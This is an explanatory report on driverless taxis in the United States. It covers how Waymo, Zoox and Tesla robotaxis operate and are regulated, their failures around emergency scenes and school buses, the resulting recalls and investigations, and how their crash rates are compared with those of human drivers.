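# Driverless taxis after the Waymo incidents: regulation, advisory panels and liability

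## What a driverless taxi is and who has authority over it

A robotaxi is a car that carries passengers for a fare while an automated driving system (ADS) drives it, usually with nobody in the driver's seat. The ADS is the hardware and software that does all the driving, within set conditions, without a human watching the road. Most American robotaxis belong to Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Amazon's Zoox and the carmaker Tesla run smaller services.

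Waymo's cars alone have completed more than 20 million trips. Robotaxis have also blocked ambulances, passed stopped school buses and driven into closed construction zones. American law mostly holds human drivers responsible when they do these things. A robotaxi has no human driver, and each agency or court that might hold its operator responsible has authority over only part of the matter.

### How a ride works

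A passenger requests the car through an app. Waymo's Las Vegas service, which opened to the public in September 2026, uses the Ojai, a four-passenger van that the Chinese carmaker Zeekr builds and Waymo equips. Waymo spent months mapping the city's roads before the opening, as Popa reported in *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas* (2026). The ADS compares its sensor readings with the stored map to locate the car far more precisely than ordinary satellite navigation can.

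From then on, the ADS repeats the same cycle many times a second. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) scan the surroundings, and software sorts the results into categories such as cars, cyclists, traffic cones and people. The software then predicts where each moving thing may go over the next few seconds. A pedestrian at the kerb might wait or step out, so the software considers both possibilities and weights them by likelihood. The ADS then picks a path and a speed that make progress, obey traffic law and leave a margin around everything nearby. Finally, it steers, brakes and accelerates to follow that path.

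The stages are a simplification, because some developers train one large neural network to do most of these tasks, with no clear boundary between detecting objects and deciding how to drive. But the distinction helps explain failures. A car that drives past a row of cones may have failed to detect them, or it may have detected them and treated the lane as open. A bystander can't distinguish the two faults, and finding out which occurred usually requires the company's own data.

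When the ADS cannot choose a plan with enough confidence, for instance when a police officer waves traffic through a red light, it can send a request to remote assistance staff, who answer its queries or suggest a path but normally do not steer the car. People who see the empty driver's seat may therefore wrongly assume that no human is involved. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, argued in Nusca's *What California regulators want from Waymo* (2026) that companies would earn more trust by being open about such limits.

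If the car still cannot go on, the ADS should bring it to a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop in a place where a crash is unlikely. California requires companies to describe how their cars do this, and what happens if the ADS fails too badly to do so, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing paper for legislators. A stop that protects the passenger can still block other road users. In December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped in the road. California now calls it a "vehicle immobilization" when a driverless car stops in a live traffic lane and needs a human to drive or retrieve it. Until the state changed its rules in April 2026, its regulator learned of these stops only from social media and the news.

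Fault-detection software can itself cause a crash. In October 2021, a test car from the developer Pony.ai hit a road divider and a traffic sign in California. A tiny rounding discrepancy had triggered a false diagnostic alert that the car was not where it should be. The automated driving system (ADS) shut down, and the car struck the sign within 2.5 seconds.

All of this happens inside the operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which the company designed its ADS. In Las Vegas, Waymo's service area covers about 24 square miles around the Strip. Regulators have given this engineering idea legal force. Companies must file their domain with the California Department of Motor Vehicles (the California DMV), and since April 2026 the department has been able to restrict it by area, type of road or weather.

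### Levels of automation

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, and most laws and regulators borrow its scheme.

| Level | What the system does | What the human must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or intervenes for a moment, as in emergency braking | Drive |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Do the rest and watch the road |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watch the road constantly and correct the system |
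| 3 | Drives, in set conditions | Take over when the system requests it |
| 4 | Drives, in set conditions, and reaches a safe stop unaided | Nothing |
| 5 | Drives anywhere a person could | Nothing |

The levels describe how the maker has divided the work between person and machine, not how skilled the machine is. The most important boundary for the law is between Levels 2 and 3, where the duty to watch the road passes from the person to the machine. Tesla's consumer product, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), can handle much of an ordinary city trip, but it is Level 2 because Tesla requires the person in the driver's seat to supervise it throughout. A robotaxi with no human driver is Level 4.

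After a crash in a Level 2 car, the police can question the driver about whether they were paying attention and can write them a ticket, and the driver's insurer will usually handle the claim. The maker may share the blame, typically because its design or advertising encouraged the driver to stop watching the road, and the dispute is then over how to split fault between the driver and the company. In a Level 4 car, the people on board are passengers, with no more duty to watch the road than someone in the back of an ordinary taxi. The dispute is instead over how the company designed, tested and ran the system, and traffic laws written for "the driver" may not apply to anyone.

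Level 3 is an awkward case between these because fault can depend on whether the system gave the human enough time to take over. Level 3 cars are rare so far. In June 2026, the Assembly counted one company with a California permit to sell them.

Tesla launched its Austin robotaxi service in June 2025 with an employee in each car to monitor the driving. The fleet there did not appear to be running without supervision until August 2026, as Bonk reported in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (2026).

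### How many there are

Waymo says it provides more than half a million rides a week. It reached that level in March 2026, up from 250,000 in April 2025, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*. Waymo appears to have kept growing since March, although its official ride figure has hardly moved. According to a tally by the forecasting firm FutureSearch, its driverless miles rose from about 3.9 million a week in the second quarter of 2026 to 6 million by late November.

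Empty cars may account for some of the difference. Waymo's cars carry no passenger for nearly half the miles they drive in California, according to state data in Hubbard's *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026). The same data show 1,528,823 rides in the state in September, or about 357,000 a week, so California probably supplies around two thirds of Waymo's business. Empty cars can also block a fire engine, so mileage is a better measure than ride counts of how much contact the public has with these vehicles.

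The best recent figure for Waymo's fleet comes from two recalls in November 2026. Each covered 4,488 cars, apparently every one the company runs (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). Waymo reportedly wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). The first target now looks very hard to meet. Waymo was in 14 cities at the start of September (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026), and Las Vegas brought the total to 15.

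Zoox is much less widely available. Its four-passenger vehicle has no steering wheel or driver's seat. Paid rides began in Las Vegas in August 2026, according to KSL's *Waymo to bring autonomous ride-hailing to Las Vegas*. Rides in San Francisco were still free in September, as TechSpot reported in *Zoox is taking on Waymo in San Francisco with free rides*. Service in Santa Monica started in November with only Zoox employees as riders, according to Hall (2026) in *Zoox Robotaxi Launches in Santa Monica*. Zoox's cars were also driving in Atlanta that month but not yet taking the public, according to CBS News' *Zoox brings robotaxis to Atlanta, with public rides still to come*. Federal permission lets Zoox deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, though this limit gives little indication of how many it has.

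Tesla's numbers are the hardest to interpret. On December 2, 2026, the company announced 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari pointed out in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it was unclear whether this included miles with a human supervisor. Waymo reports more than 270 million miles through June, all without a human driver. Tesla's newest robotaxi, the two-door Cybercab, has no pedals or steering wheel. It operates in Austin and Dallas, and is due to start in Miami on December 10. Hale (2026), in *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*, found that riders had logged only 518 of the cars on the state's register, so registrations are weak evidence of how many are in service.

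### Who regulates what

In the United States, the federal government usually regulates the vehicle and the states regulate the driving. The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), writes the federal motor vehicle safety standards, which are binding rules on matters such as brakes, lights and airbags. Manufacturers certify that their own cars comply, and NHTSA does not approve a model before it goes on sale. The agency also oversees recalls and collects crash reports from companies that run an automated driving system (ADS).

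States license drivers, register cars, write traffic codes and set insurance requirements. State law also governs most injury lawsuits. In California, two agencies regulate robotaxis. The DMV decides whether a car may drive on public roads without a human driver, and the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates taxi-like services, decides whether it may carry paying passengers. Other states require far less of robotaxi companies.

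The division worked because the car and the driver were separate. An ADS is equipment that is also the driver, so both levels of government have a plausible claim to it. A rule about how well the software must handle a construction zone could be a vehicle standard or a driving test. No federal standard currently covers this. On July 30, 2026, NHTSA announced work on a first national performance standard, with a three-year, $5 million partnership to develop it (Fischer, *Green Lights and Red Flags*, 2026).

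Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy had asked Congress a week earlier for a voluntary pilot program with power to override state laws, which lawyers call preemption. He argued that companies should not face a "patchwork" of state rules. That argument has some force for a company entering its fifteenth city. But if preemption takes effect before the national standard does, it removes the state checks with nothing to replace them.

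Cities have the least authority over driverless taxis, though they often deal most directly with the problems the cars cause. In January 2023 San Francisco's county transportation authority objected to Waymo's plan to offer commercial service throughout the city, citing 911 calls about erratic driving and about cars that had blocked traffic for minutes or hours. It could only ask the Public Utilities Commission to refuse, and that August the commission approved paid service around the clock. Many states go further and forbid their cities to regulate driverless cars at all. Local governments keep some bargaining power where they own the property. Clark County, for example, runs the Las Vegas airport, and Waymo picks up passengers there only in dedicated zones.

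### Four kinds of responsibility

"Holding Waymo responsible" can mean several different things, and much public argument runs them together.

Each state decides whether a company may operate driverless taxis there. Its regulators judge whether the fleet will be safe if it keeps running. In states that issue permits, they can restrict or withdraw a company's permit before anyone gets hurt, but the decision applies only within that state.

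Traffic penalties punish a human driver for a single act, such as running a red light, with a fine, points on a license or, in bad cases, jail. These penalties fit a company poorly. California lets a police officer issue a notice of noncompliance to the company, which must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours. The federal position is even vaguer. In July 2026 NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, reminded developers that people who impede emergency crews face fines and even jail. Axios noted in *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* that it was unclear how the agency would punish a company for the same thing.

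Federal recall law requires a company that finds a safety defect to report it to NHTSA and repair every affected vehicle at no charge to the owner. A robotaxi recall is usually a software change that the company sends to its own fleet, so the cars don't have to go back to a garage. Waymo had dealt with one of its two November problems before it filed the recall notice.

Civil damages are money paid to the person who was hurt. To get it, that person normally has to bring a claim and show either that someone failed to take reasonable care (negligence) or that a product was defective (product liability). Choosing whom to sue can be complicated. For example, a rider in Nashville may book through Lyft and travel in a car that one company built and Waymo fitted with its ADS.

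The four operate separately, and action on one does not guarantee action on another. After the Pony.ai crash in 2021, California withdrew the company's permit and later let it return with a safety driver on board. NHTSA handled a recall of three cars and accepted the corrected code as a sufficient remedy. Nobody was hurt, but if the car had hit a pedestrian, neither the permit action nor the recall would have covered the hospital bill.

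### Main events of 2025 and 2026

The dates of the June and November 2026 recalls come from Miller's *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (2026) and Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

- **April 2025:** Waymo passes 250,000 paid rides a week.
- **June 2025:** Tesla starts its Austin robotaxi service with a human monitor in each car.
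- **November 2025:** Waymo begins taking passengers on California freeways.
- **December 2025:** Waymo recalls its software over stopped school buses; a San Francisco power cut strands its cars.
- **March 2026:** Waymo reaches 500,000 paid rides a week.
- **April 28, 2026:** The California DMV completes its largest rule change since 2018.
- **May 2026:** Waymo pauses freeway rides nationwide after its cars enter construction zones.
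- **June 2026:** Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 cars over the construction-zone problem.
- **July 8, 2026:** NHTSA warns developers about interference with police, fire and ambulance crews.
- **July 30, 2026:** NHTSA clears Zoox's commercial deployment and announces work on a national standard.
- **September 2026:** Waymo opens in Denver, San Diego, Tampa and Las Vegas.
- **November 11, 2026:** California bars Waymo's driverless cars from freeways.
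- **November 20, 2026:** Waymo announces two recalls, over closed freeway lanes and police directing traffic.

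## How driverless cars fail around emergencies, police officers and school buses

At an emergency scene, responders can override the ordinary rules of the road. Firefighters may close a lane that the car's map shows as open, and a police officer may wave traffic through a red light. Human drivers usually cope by watching the officer and copying the car in front. An automated driving system (ADS) has to complete several tasks to do the same, and robotaxis have failed at each of them.

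### What a car must do at an emergency scene

The automated driving system (ADS) has to detect an emergency scene, preferably early enough to stay out of it. The car should pull over for a moving ambulance, whereas a parked fire engine with hoses on the ground usually means the street is closed. On June 20, 2026, a Zoox car drove through smoke into a fire scene, according to Live in the Future. The newsletter post *Mid-Summer News* reports that Zoox has since recalled software over this behavior.

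In October 2025, a Waymo drove into a fire scene in Austin, Texas, and backed over a hose. It was still stuck there after firefighters filled the hose with pressurized water. Matt Holmes, a battalion chief in the city's fire department, told council members in April 2026 that this compromised firefighters' tactics and safety, The Austin Chronicle reported.

The ADS must also recognize who has authority to direct traffic, because a police officer's signals override a traffic light and a bystander's do not. Developers have some reason for caution, since anyone in a bright vest could misdirect a car that obeyed every gesture. The software must then interpret the officer's signal, which may be a sweep of the arm or a flashlight at night, and may be meant for a different car. Lieutenant William White of the Austin police told the same council meeting that driverless cars had struggled with human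 traffic control since July 2023. They complied with traffic lights more than with the officers overruling them. In November 2026, Waymo was still recalling software over its response to police directing traffic.

Even when the ADS interprets the instruction correctly, it still has to plan a way out. The sensible route may require reversing or crossing a solid line, which the ADS normally avoids. If it finds no acceptable plan, it stops the car, even if the car is in front of an ambulance.

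Finally, if the car needs help, the ADS can send a request to remote assistance staff, and first responders can call the company or drive the car themselves. The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* (2026) reports that the news site TechCrunch found at least six cases through March 2026 in which responders had to take control of a Waymo during an emergency. Morrison, the NHTSA administrator, said in an interview in Transport Topics' *NHTSA takes aim at autonomous car mishaps in rulemaking push* (2026) that crews are "not bringing extra people to drive the vehicle off", so whoever moves the car is taken away from other work.

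Companies can avoid most of these difficulties with a geofence, an area marked on their digital map that the software keeps cars out of. City staff in Austin expect companies to geofence the area within roughly 1,000 feet of a major emergency. But the company must learn of the emergency quickly for this to work, and a geofence does little for cars already inside it.

### The Austin shooting of March 1, 2026

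On March 1, 2026, a gunman opened fire at a bar on West Sixth Street in Austin, killing three people and injuring 15. The first 911 call came at 1:58 a.m. Commander Roger Patterson of the county's emergency medical service testified that about eight minutes after the call, a Waymo stopped in the middle of Nueces Street and blocked an ambulance.

A Waymo robotaxi blocked an ambulance responding to a mass shooting in Austin when it tried to make a U-turn and stopped sideways across the road (Axios, *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting*). Waymo confirmed that the car was on its way to collect a rider. The ambulance driver found another route.

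A police officer arrived about 30 seconds into a bystander's video of the standoff. He scanned a QR code on the car to reach Waymo's staff and got into the driver's seat about half a minute later. He took nearly another minute to disengage the automated driving system and drive the car into a nearby parking garage, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators*. Waymo said the whole episode lasted less than three minutes.

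A second blockage, at Sixth and Guadalupe, got less attention and was arguably more serious. Firefighters had set up an ambulance corridor nearby when they found four or five Waymos queued at the junction, with ambulances backing up behind them. Police and firefighters tried to wave the cars south for several minutes, through several cycles of the traffic light. Holmes said the hand signals did not work. The cars left only after responders contacted Waymo's remote assistance staff.

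The geofence did not prevent either blockage. It was set up slowly, and Patterson said it was "significantly smaller" than the 1,000-foot radius his service expected.

Officials found that the Nueces Street blockage did not affect patient care. Captain Christa Stedman, an emergency medical service spokesperson, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that crews train for such problems and that the officer resolved this one without a significant impact on patients or the wider response. There is no obvious reason to doubt this, since the ambulance could take another route. But Stedman described interference with one ambulance, and the finding that officials repeated in April concerned Nueces Street, so it is weaker evidence about the queue at Guadalupe. The outcome also depended on a clear alternative route and a trained officer nearby, and a company can't count on either.

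Waymo sent nobody to the April 29 council meeting where Patterson, Holmes and White testified. It told the Chronicle that it had already answered all the officials' questions and given them a detailed, confidential overview that included its planned changes. The public therefore cannot tell whether the cars at Guadalupe failed to detect the officers' gestures or detected them and still waited for the light. The council could not require more from Waymo, because Texas has barred its cities from regulating driverless cars since 2017.

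Austin keeps a public dashboard of complaints, which held 248 reports about driverless cars by the time of the meeting. The reports are unverified, cover every company since 2023, and include collisions, near misses, stalled cars and ignored police directions. In March, the dashboard listed 172 incidents involving Waymo since July 2024 and classed about a third of them as safety issues, according to Axios' *Austin shooting puts spotlight on Waymo*. An incident appears only if a resident calls the city or a department files a report, so the dashboard probably misses some failures and includes some mistaken complaints. It's useful for spotting types of problems, but a poor guide to how often they happen.

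### Remote assistance and the San Francisco blockages

Waymo's most experienced remote assistance agents are on its US-based Event Response Team, which handles police encounters, collisions and towing. In early 2026 Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for more than 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. Half were in Arizona or Michigan and half in the Philippines.

That ratio can work when requests are infrequent and unrelated to one another. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of 3,000 cars requests help once an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds. The cars send 50 requests a minute and 70 agents can answer 140, so waits are short. Then a power cut leaves 800 cars among dark traffic lights, and each needs help after every two minutes of driving. Those cars alone send 400 requests a minute at first. Even if the agents ignored the rest of the fleet, they could answer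 each of the 800 only about once every six minutes, and the cars would spend roughly two thirds of that time waiting, many of them in traffic lanes. Hiring more agents would help, but the company would be paying for extra staff it might need only a few times a year.

During the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, Waymo's cars stalled nearly 1,600 times, each time for at least two minutes, according to The Machine Herald (2026), which drew on TechCrunch's reporting. Staff had to retrieve more than 60 cars by hand during the three-hour blackout, according to Waymo's count in WIRED's *Emergency First Responders Say Waymos Are Getting Worse*.

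First responders couldn't reliably reach Waymo by phone either. Mary Ellen Carroll, the city's emergency management chief, said one 911 operator waited 53 minutes on the company's hotline. California now requires companies to answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds. Carroll also warned that a surge of 911 calls about stranded cars can keep people with life-threatening emergencies waiting. At a hearing in March, Alan Wong, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, objected that first responders "should not be AAA roadside assistance". Waymo says it has since changed some internal policies and increased its training for responders.

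The streets jammed again on July 4, 2026, this time around a fireworks display. Dozens of Waymos got stuck in traffic lanes and blocked shuttles run by Muni, San Francisco's transit agency, and crews had to tow some of the cars. This account comes from Witherite Law, a firm that represents injured people and campaigns for stricter rules, which described a letter Mayor Daniel Lurie sent to California's transportation secretary on July 16. Lurie asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies. He had promoted Waymo's growth as good for the city's economy and image, so his criticism is harder to dismiss as hostility to the technology.

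The head of San Francisco's fire department said that Waymos now frequently block fire station exits, according to AI Directory's summary of the WIRED story. Neither account gives a count, so it is hard to tell whether the cars have become worse or there are just more of them.

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts questioned seven of the companies about how much they rely on remote staff, and on March 31 he sent NHTSA his findings. Markey (2026) reported that the companies varied widely in where their remote assistants worked, what qualifications they required and how much connection delay they tolerated. The companies refused to disclose how often assistants intervene. Markey accepted that remote assistance is not inherently unsafe and may be a valuable backup, but he asked NHTSA to open an investigation.

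Markey treats the missing figure mainly as a test of how autonomous the cars are, but it matters at least as much for emergencies. Without it, nobody outside the companies can estimate how large a surge their staff could handle, or whether the fleet has grown too large for them to support.

### Stopped school buses

When an American school bus picks up or drops off children, it flashes red lights and extends a stop sign on a hinged arm. Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop and remain stopped. On September 22, 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta came out of a side street and stopped beside a bus. It then drove around the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and continued past the extended stop arm on the other side.

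NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17 after seeing a media report. Its investigators reasoned in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that similar incidents were likely because Waymo's automated driving system was covering about two million miles a week. The Austin school district was already documenting such incidents, using cameras on its buses.

Waymo's engineers traced the problem to a feature meant to keep the ADS from holding up "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the ADS predicted other road users' behavior. After that, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributed 12 traffic citations and no collisions to this behavior. The fix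 made the ADS prioritize staying stopped over getting out of the way.

The table sets the Austin school district's count of illegal passes against Waymo's attempts to stop them.

| Date | What happened | Austin total since August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| November 5, 2025 | Waymo starts installing the fix and reassures the district | 14 |
| November 17 | Waymo finishes installing it | – |
| November 20 | The district demands that the cars stay off the roads at bus times | 19 |
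| Early December | Waymo announces a recall of 3,067 vehicles | 20 |
| Mid-January 2026 | The district repeats its demand | 24 |
| Early March | The district reports how many tickets it has issued | 25 |

These totals are much more reliable than the dashboard complaints. The district's police ticketed the violations, and Waymo paid every ticket on time, according to assistant chief Travis Pickford. The November total comes from Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter to Waymo in which the district's lawyers described a car passing a bus while a student was still in the road. The next two totals come from CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* and School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

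Waymo was still installing the update until November 17, so it was premature for the district's lawyers to argue that five violations after November 5 proved it was not working. The violations in December and January are better evidence for their claim. But the pace seems to have dropped, from about 1.5 violations a week in the autumn to six in the following fifteen weeks, though these included school holidays. The update probably helped but did not end the violations.

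Waymo refused to keep its cars off the roads while school buses were running. At a meeting in November, Pickford said, it rejected the district's view that the cars endangered students, and it refused the halt again when it announced the recall, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The district had asked for about eight hours a day, which would have cost Waymo a good deal of business. But the district wanted only a temporary halt while children were demonstrably at risk, and Waymo could have limited it to streets on bus routes.

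One of the January violations had a different cause, human error. On January 12, an empty Waymo stopped for a bus on East Oltorf Street and sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and can recommend changes but not order them, described the sequence in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The ADS had cautiously stopped and requested help, and no change to the courtesy feature would have prevented the agent's mistake.

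Five other vehicles passed the same bus during that stop. Waymo says its record around school buses is better than that of human drivers, but an opinion article in School Transportation News disputed this. Pickford answers that people tend not to reoffend after a ticket, whereas "the Waymos were not learning". The comparison is not quite fair to either side, because one faulty software release can put the same mistake into thousands of cars at once, but one good release can remove it from all of them, which no ticket can do for human drivers. Settling the matter would require knowing how many stopped buses the cars had met. NHTSA asked for that number for each vehicle in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025).

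On November 6, 2026, NHTSA replaced its original investigation with a "recall query" covering 2,895 vehicles, to examine whether the fix was adequate. The agency said that most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Violations therefore continued, but they may have become far less frequent per car. The faulty behavior had existed for only about two months before the fix, while nearly a year had passed since, during which the fleet grew.

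Most of the Austin tickets predate the fix, so the agency must also be counting many cases beyond them. It has kept the total confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) pointed out, so outsiders can't work out a rate. Waymo says it has received no citations since March. That is encouraging if true, but schools were closed for much of the summer, and a car is cited only if a camera or a police officer catches it.

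No child appears to have been hurt in these incidents. A Waymo struck and slightly injured a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica on January 23, 2026, but she had run out from behind a double-parked SUV. NHTSA and the NTSB are investigating that crash separately.

### NHTSA's letter to the developers

In a July 8 letter to developers, Morrison described a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders over several months (NHTSA, 2026). Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. He named no company or incident. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) cited a recent case, reported by local media in Dallas, in which a Waymo partly blocked fire trucks on their way to a burning apartment building in late May.

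Morrison insisted that emergency scenes are "not rare or extreme 'edge cases'", meaning unusual circumstances that a design doesn't cover. Developers can't foresee every edge case, so they may reasonably launch with some unsolved and let remote staff deal with them. Morrison was arguing that this doesn't excuse failures at emergency scenes. He called the inability to handle such scenes a "functional insufficiency", an engineering term for a shortcoming in the design of a system that otherwise works as designed.

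Waymo declined to comment to Axios on the letter, but a spokesperson responded elsewhere that its cars encounter active emergency vehicles 50,000 times a week in California alone and interact with them appropriately in the overwhelming majority of cases, according to Live in the Future. The company also said it had trained more than 35,000 first responders.

The first figure supports Morrison at least as much as it supports Waymo. Encounters that happen 50,000 times a week in one state are too common to be edge cases, and a 99.9% success rate would still leave 50 failures a week there. The total also seems to combine easy encounters, such as an ambulance passing in the other direction, with harder ones, such as a street full of hoses and police officers. A high overall success rate could hide a poor one at the scenes that worry fire departments. Training helped the officer on Nueces Street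 move a car quickly, but it can't make a car interpret hand signals.

The letter had little legal force. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, described it as a call to action that set no performance standard. Morrison had promised only to schedule meetings by the end of July to hear the companies' solutions, though some reports presented that date as a deadline for them to fix the problem. Axios' *Future of Mobility* (2026) reported that by mid-July NHTSA had not opened a formal safety investigation, which it often does for similar concerns. A formal investigation gives the agency much more leverage. In the school-bus case, it could demand video of every incident and threaten fines of up to $27,874 per violation per day if Waymo failed to answer.

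Representative Kevin Mullin, a California Democrat, introduced a bill in late July that would require NHTSA to set minimum safety standards for how driverless cars interact with first responders. Lurie publicly backed the bill on July 28 (DiFeliciantonio, 2026, *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*). But the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* judged that Congress was unlikely to pass federal standards for driverless cars in the current session.

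Part of the problem may be fixable without a new law. More than 5,000 American agencies have fitted emergency vehicles, tow trucks or school buses with equipment from Haas Alert, a Chicago company, that sends digital warnings to nearby drivers. Robotaxi companies could use the same warnings to route cars away from a scene before their sensors could detect it. Brock Aun, Haas Alert's chief strategy officer, told Axios that the company was in contact with all the major developers but had no trials to announce. He said developers have been reluctant because they prefer sensing systems built into the car to anything that depends on a cloud connection. Aun has a product to sell, but his case for the warnings fits what happened in Austin, where cars were already in the ambulances' way before anyone got them to move.

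## How the safety of driverless cars is measured

Most of the failures described so far involved no collision, so they don't affect the statistic Waymo cites most often, its rate of crashes per mile. That rate is still the best available evidence on whether driverless taxis injure fewer people than human drivers would. Researchers must make several choices to calculate it, some of which change the result a good deal.

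### Comparing a crash rate with a human benchmark

The basic measure of a driverless fleet's safety is its number of crashes per mile driven, compared with the same rate for human drivers. Researchers use a rate rather than a raw count because a growing fleet will usually have more crashes even if its driving improves.

Crash records for robotaxis and human drivers are hard to compare because robotaxi companies have had to report even minor scrapes to NHTSA, while most human crashes enter state databases only if the police file a report. Researchers therefore focus on outcomes that both sources record fairly reliably, such as injuries or airbag deployments.

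NHTSA estimates that even among injury crashes, about 32% are never reported to the police, so every 68 recorded crashes represent about 100 actual ones. Dividing the recorded human rate by 0.68 corrects for this and raises the rate by 47%. Waymo's *Safety Impact*, the web page where the company publishes its results, applies this correction to injury crashes in general but not to airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably makes Waymo look slightly worse in those comparisons than it should.

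Location matters too, since people crash more often in dense districts than in quiet ones. Waymo takes police records and mileage estimates from the counties where it operates, and excludes freeways and vehicles other than passenger cars. It then gives more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most. It cannot match the time of day, because the mileage data for human drivers are annual averages. Quartz (2026) therefore overstated how close the match is when it described the comparison as one with people driving identical routes over the same period.

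A crash rate can count either crashes or the vehicles involved in them. American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi company counts each of its own cars that crashes, so 3.3 is the fair comparison. Using 1.9 would make robotaxis look almost twice as dangerous as they are compared with human drivers.

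### Waymo's analysis

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The table compares Waymo's crashes on surface streets with the number it estimates human drivers would have had over the same distance. The totals in the first three rows are derived from the crash reductions Waymo publishes.

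| Type of crash | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Injury, at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Injury, involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury, involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Injury, rear-end | 169 | 88 | 48% |

Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. Rear-end collisions make up nearly half of its remaining injury crashes, and in most of them another driver probably ran into the Waymo. An automated driving system (ADS) has less control over its distance from the car behind than from the car in front.

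Statisticians usually express "82% fewer" as a rate ratio, which here is 183 divided by 1,024, or 0.18. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference from human drivers. Chance affects the count, so the same fleet driving the same distance again might have 170 injury crashes or 200. Under the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare, independent events, the relative uncertainty of a count is roughly one divided by its square root. An approximate 95% confidence interval is therefore:

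0.179 × exp(±1.96 / √183) = 0.155 to 0.207

The data are consistent with a true reduction of 79% to 85%. The benchmark adds hardly any random error because it comes from billions of miles of human driving. The shortcut is too crude for only three serious crashes, but an exact calculation gives a reduction of 85% to 99%. Waymo counts a crash as serious only when a police report confirms it, and marks the case as unknown if it can't get the report in time. A few missing reports could double the count, though even six crashes would be 90% fewer than expected.

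These intervals account only for chance and would not show whether the benchmark was too high. Without its correction for unreported injury crashes, for example, the 82% falls to about 74%, so most of Waymo's advantage remains.

The method comes from peer-reviewed papers by Waymo's researchers in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that the first, by Kusano and colleagues, found an 80% lower rate of injury crashes and a 55% lower rate of police-reported crashes over 7.1 million miles. The second, published in 2025, covered 56.7 million miles and broke the results down by type of crash. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that it found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries. Waymo's figures have stayed fairly stable while its mileage has grown almost fortyfold.

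### The Insurance Institute's study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by car insurers, addressed the reporting problem by leaving the human figures unchanged and removing robotaxi crashes that an ordinary driver would never have reported (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026, *Rise of the machines*).

The researchers started with 1,692 reports that companies had sent to NHTSA about crashes between July 2021 and December 2024. Many were duplicates, and removing them left 977 incidents. The researchers then dropped about a quarter of these because a human had been driving, the car was on private property, or nothing resembling a crash had occurred. In one excluded type of incident, the arm of a parking gate struck the car.

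That left 736 crashes. The researchers read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors or company name. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159, of which 64 involved a Waymo with no human driver.

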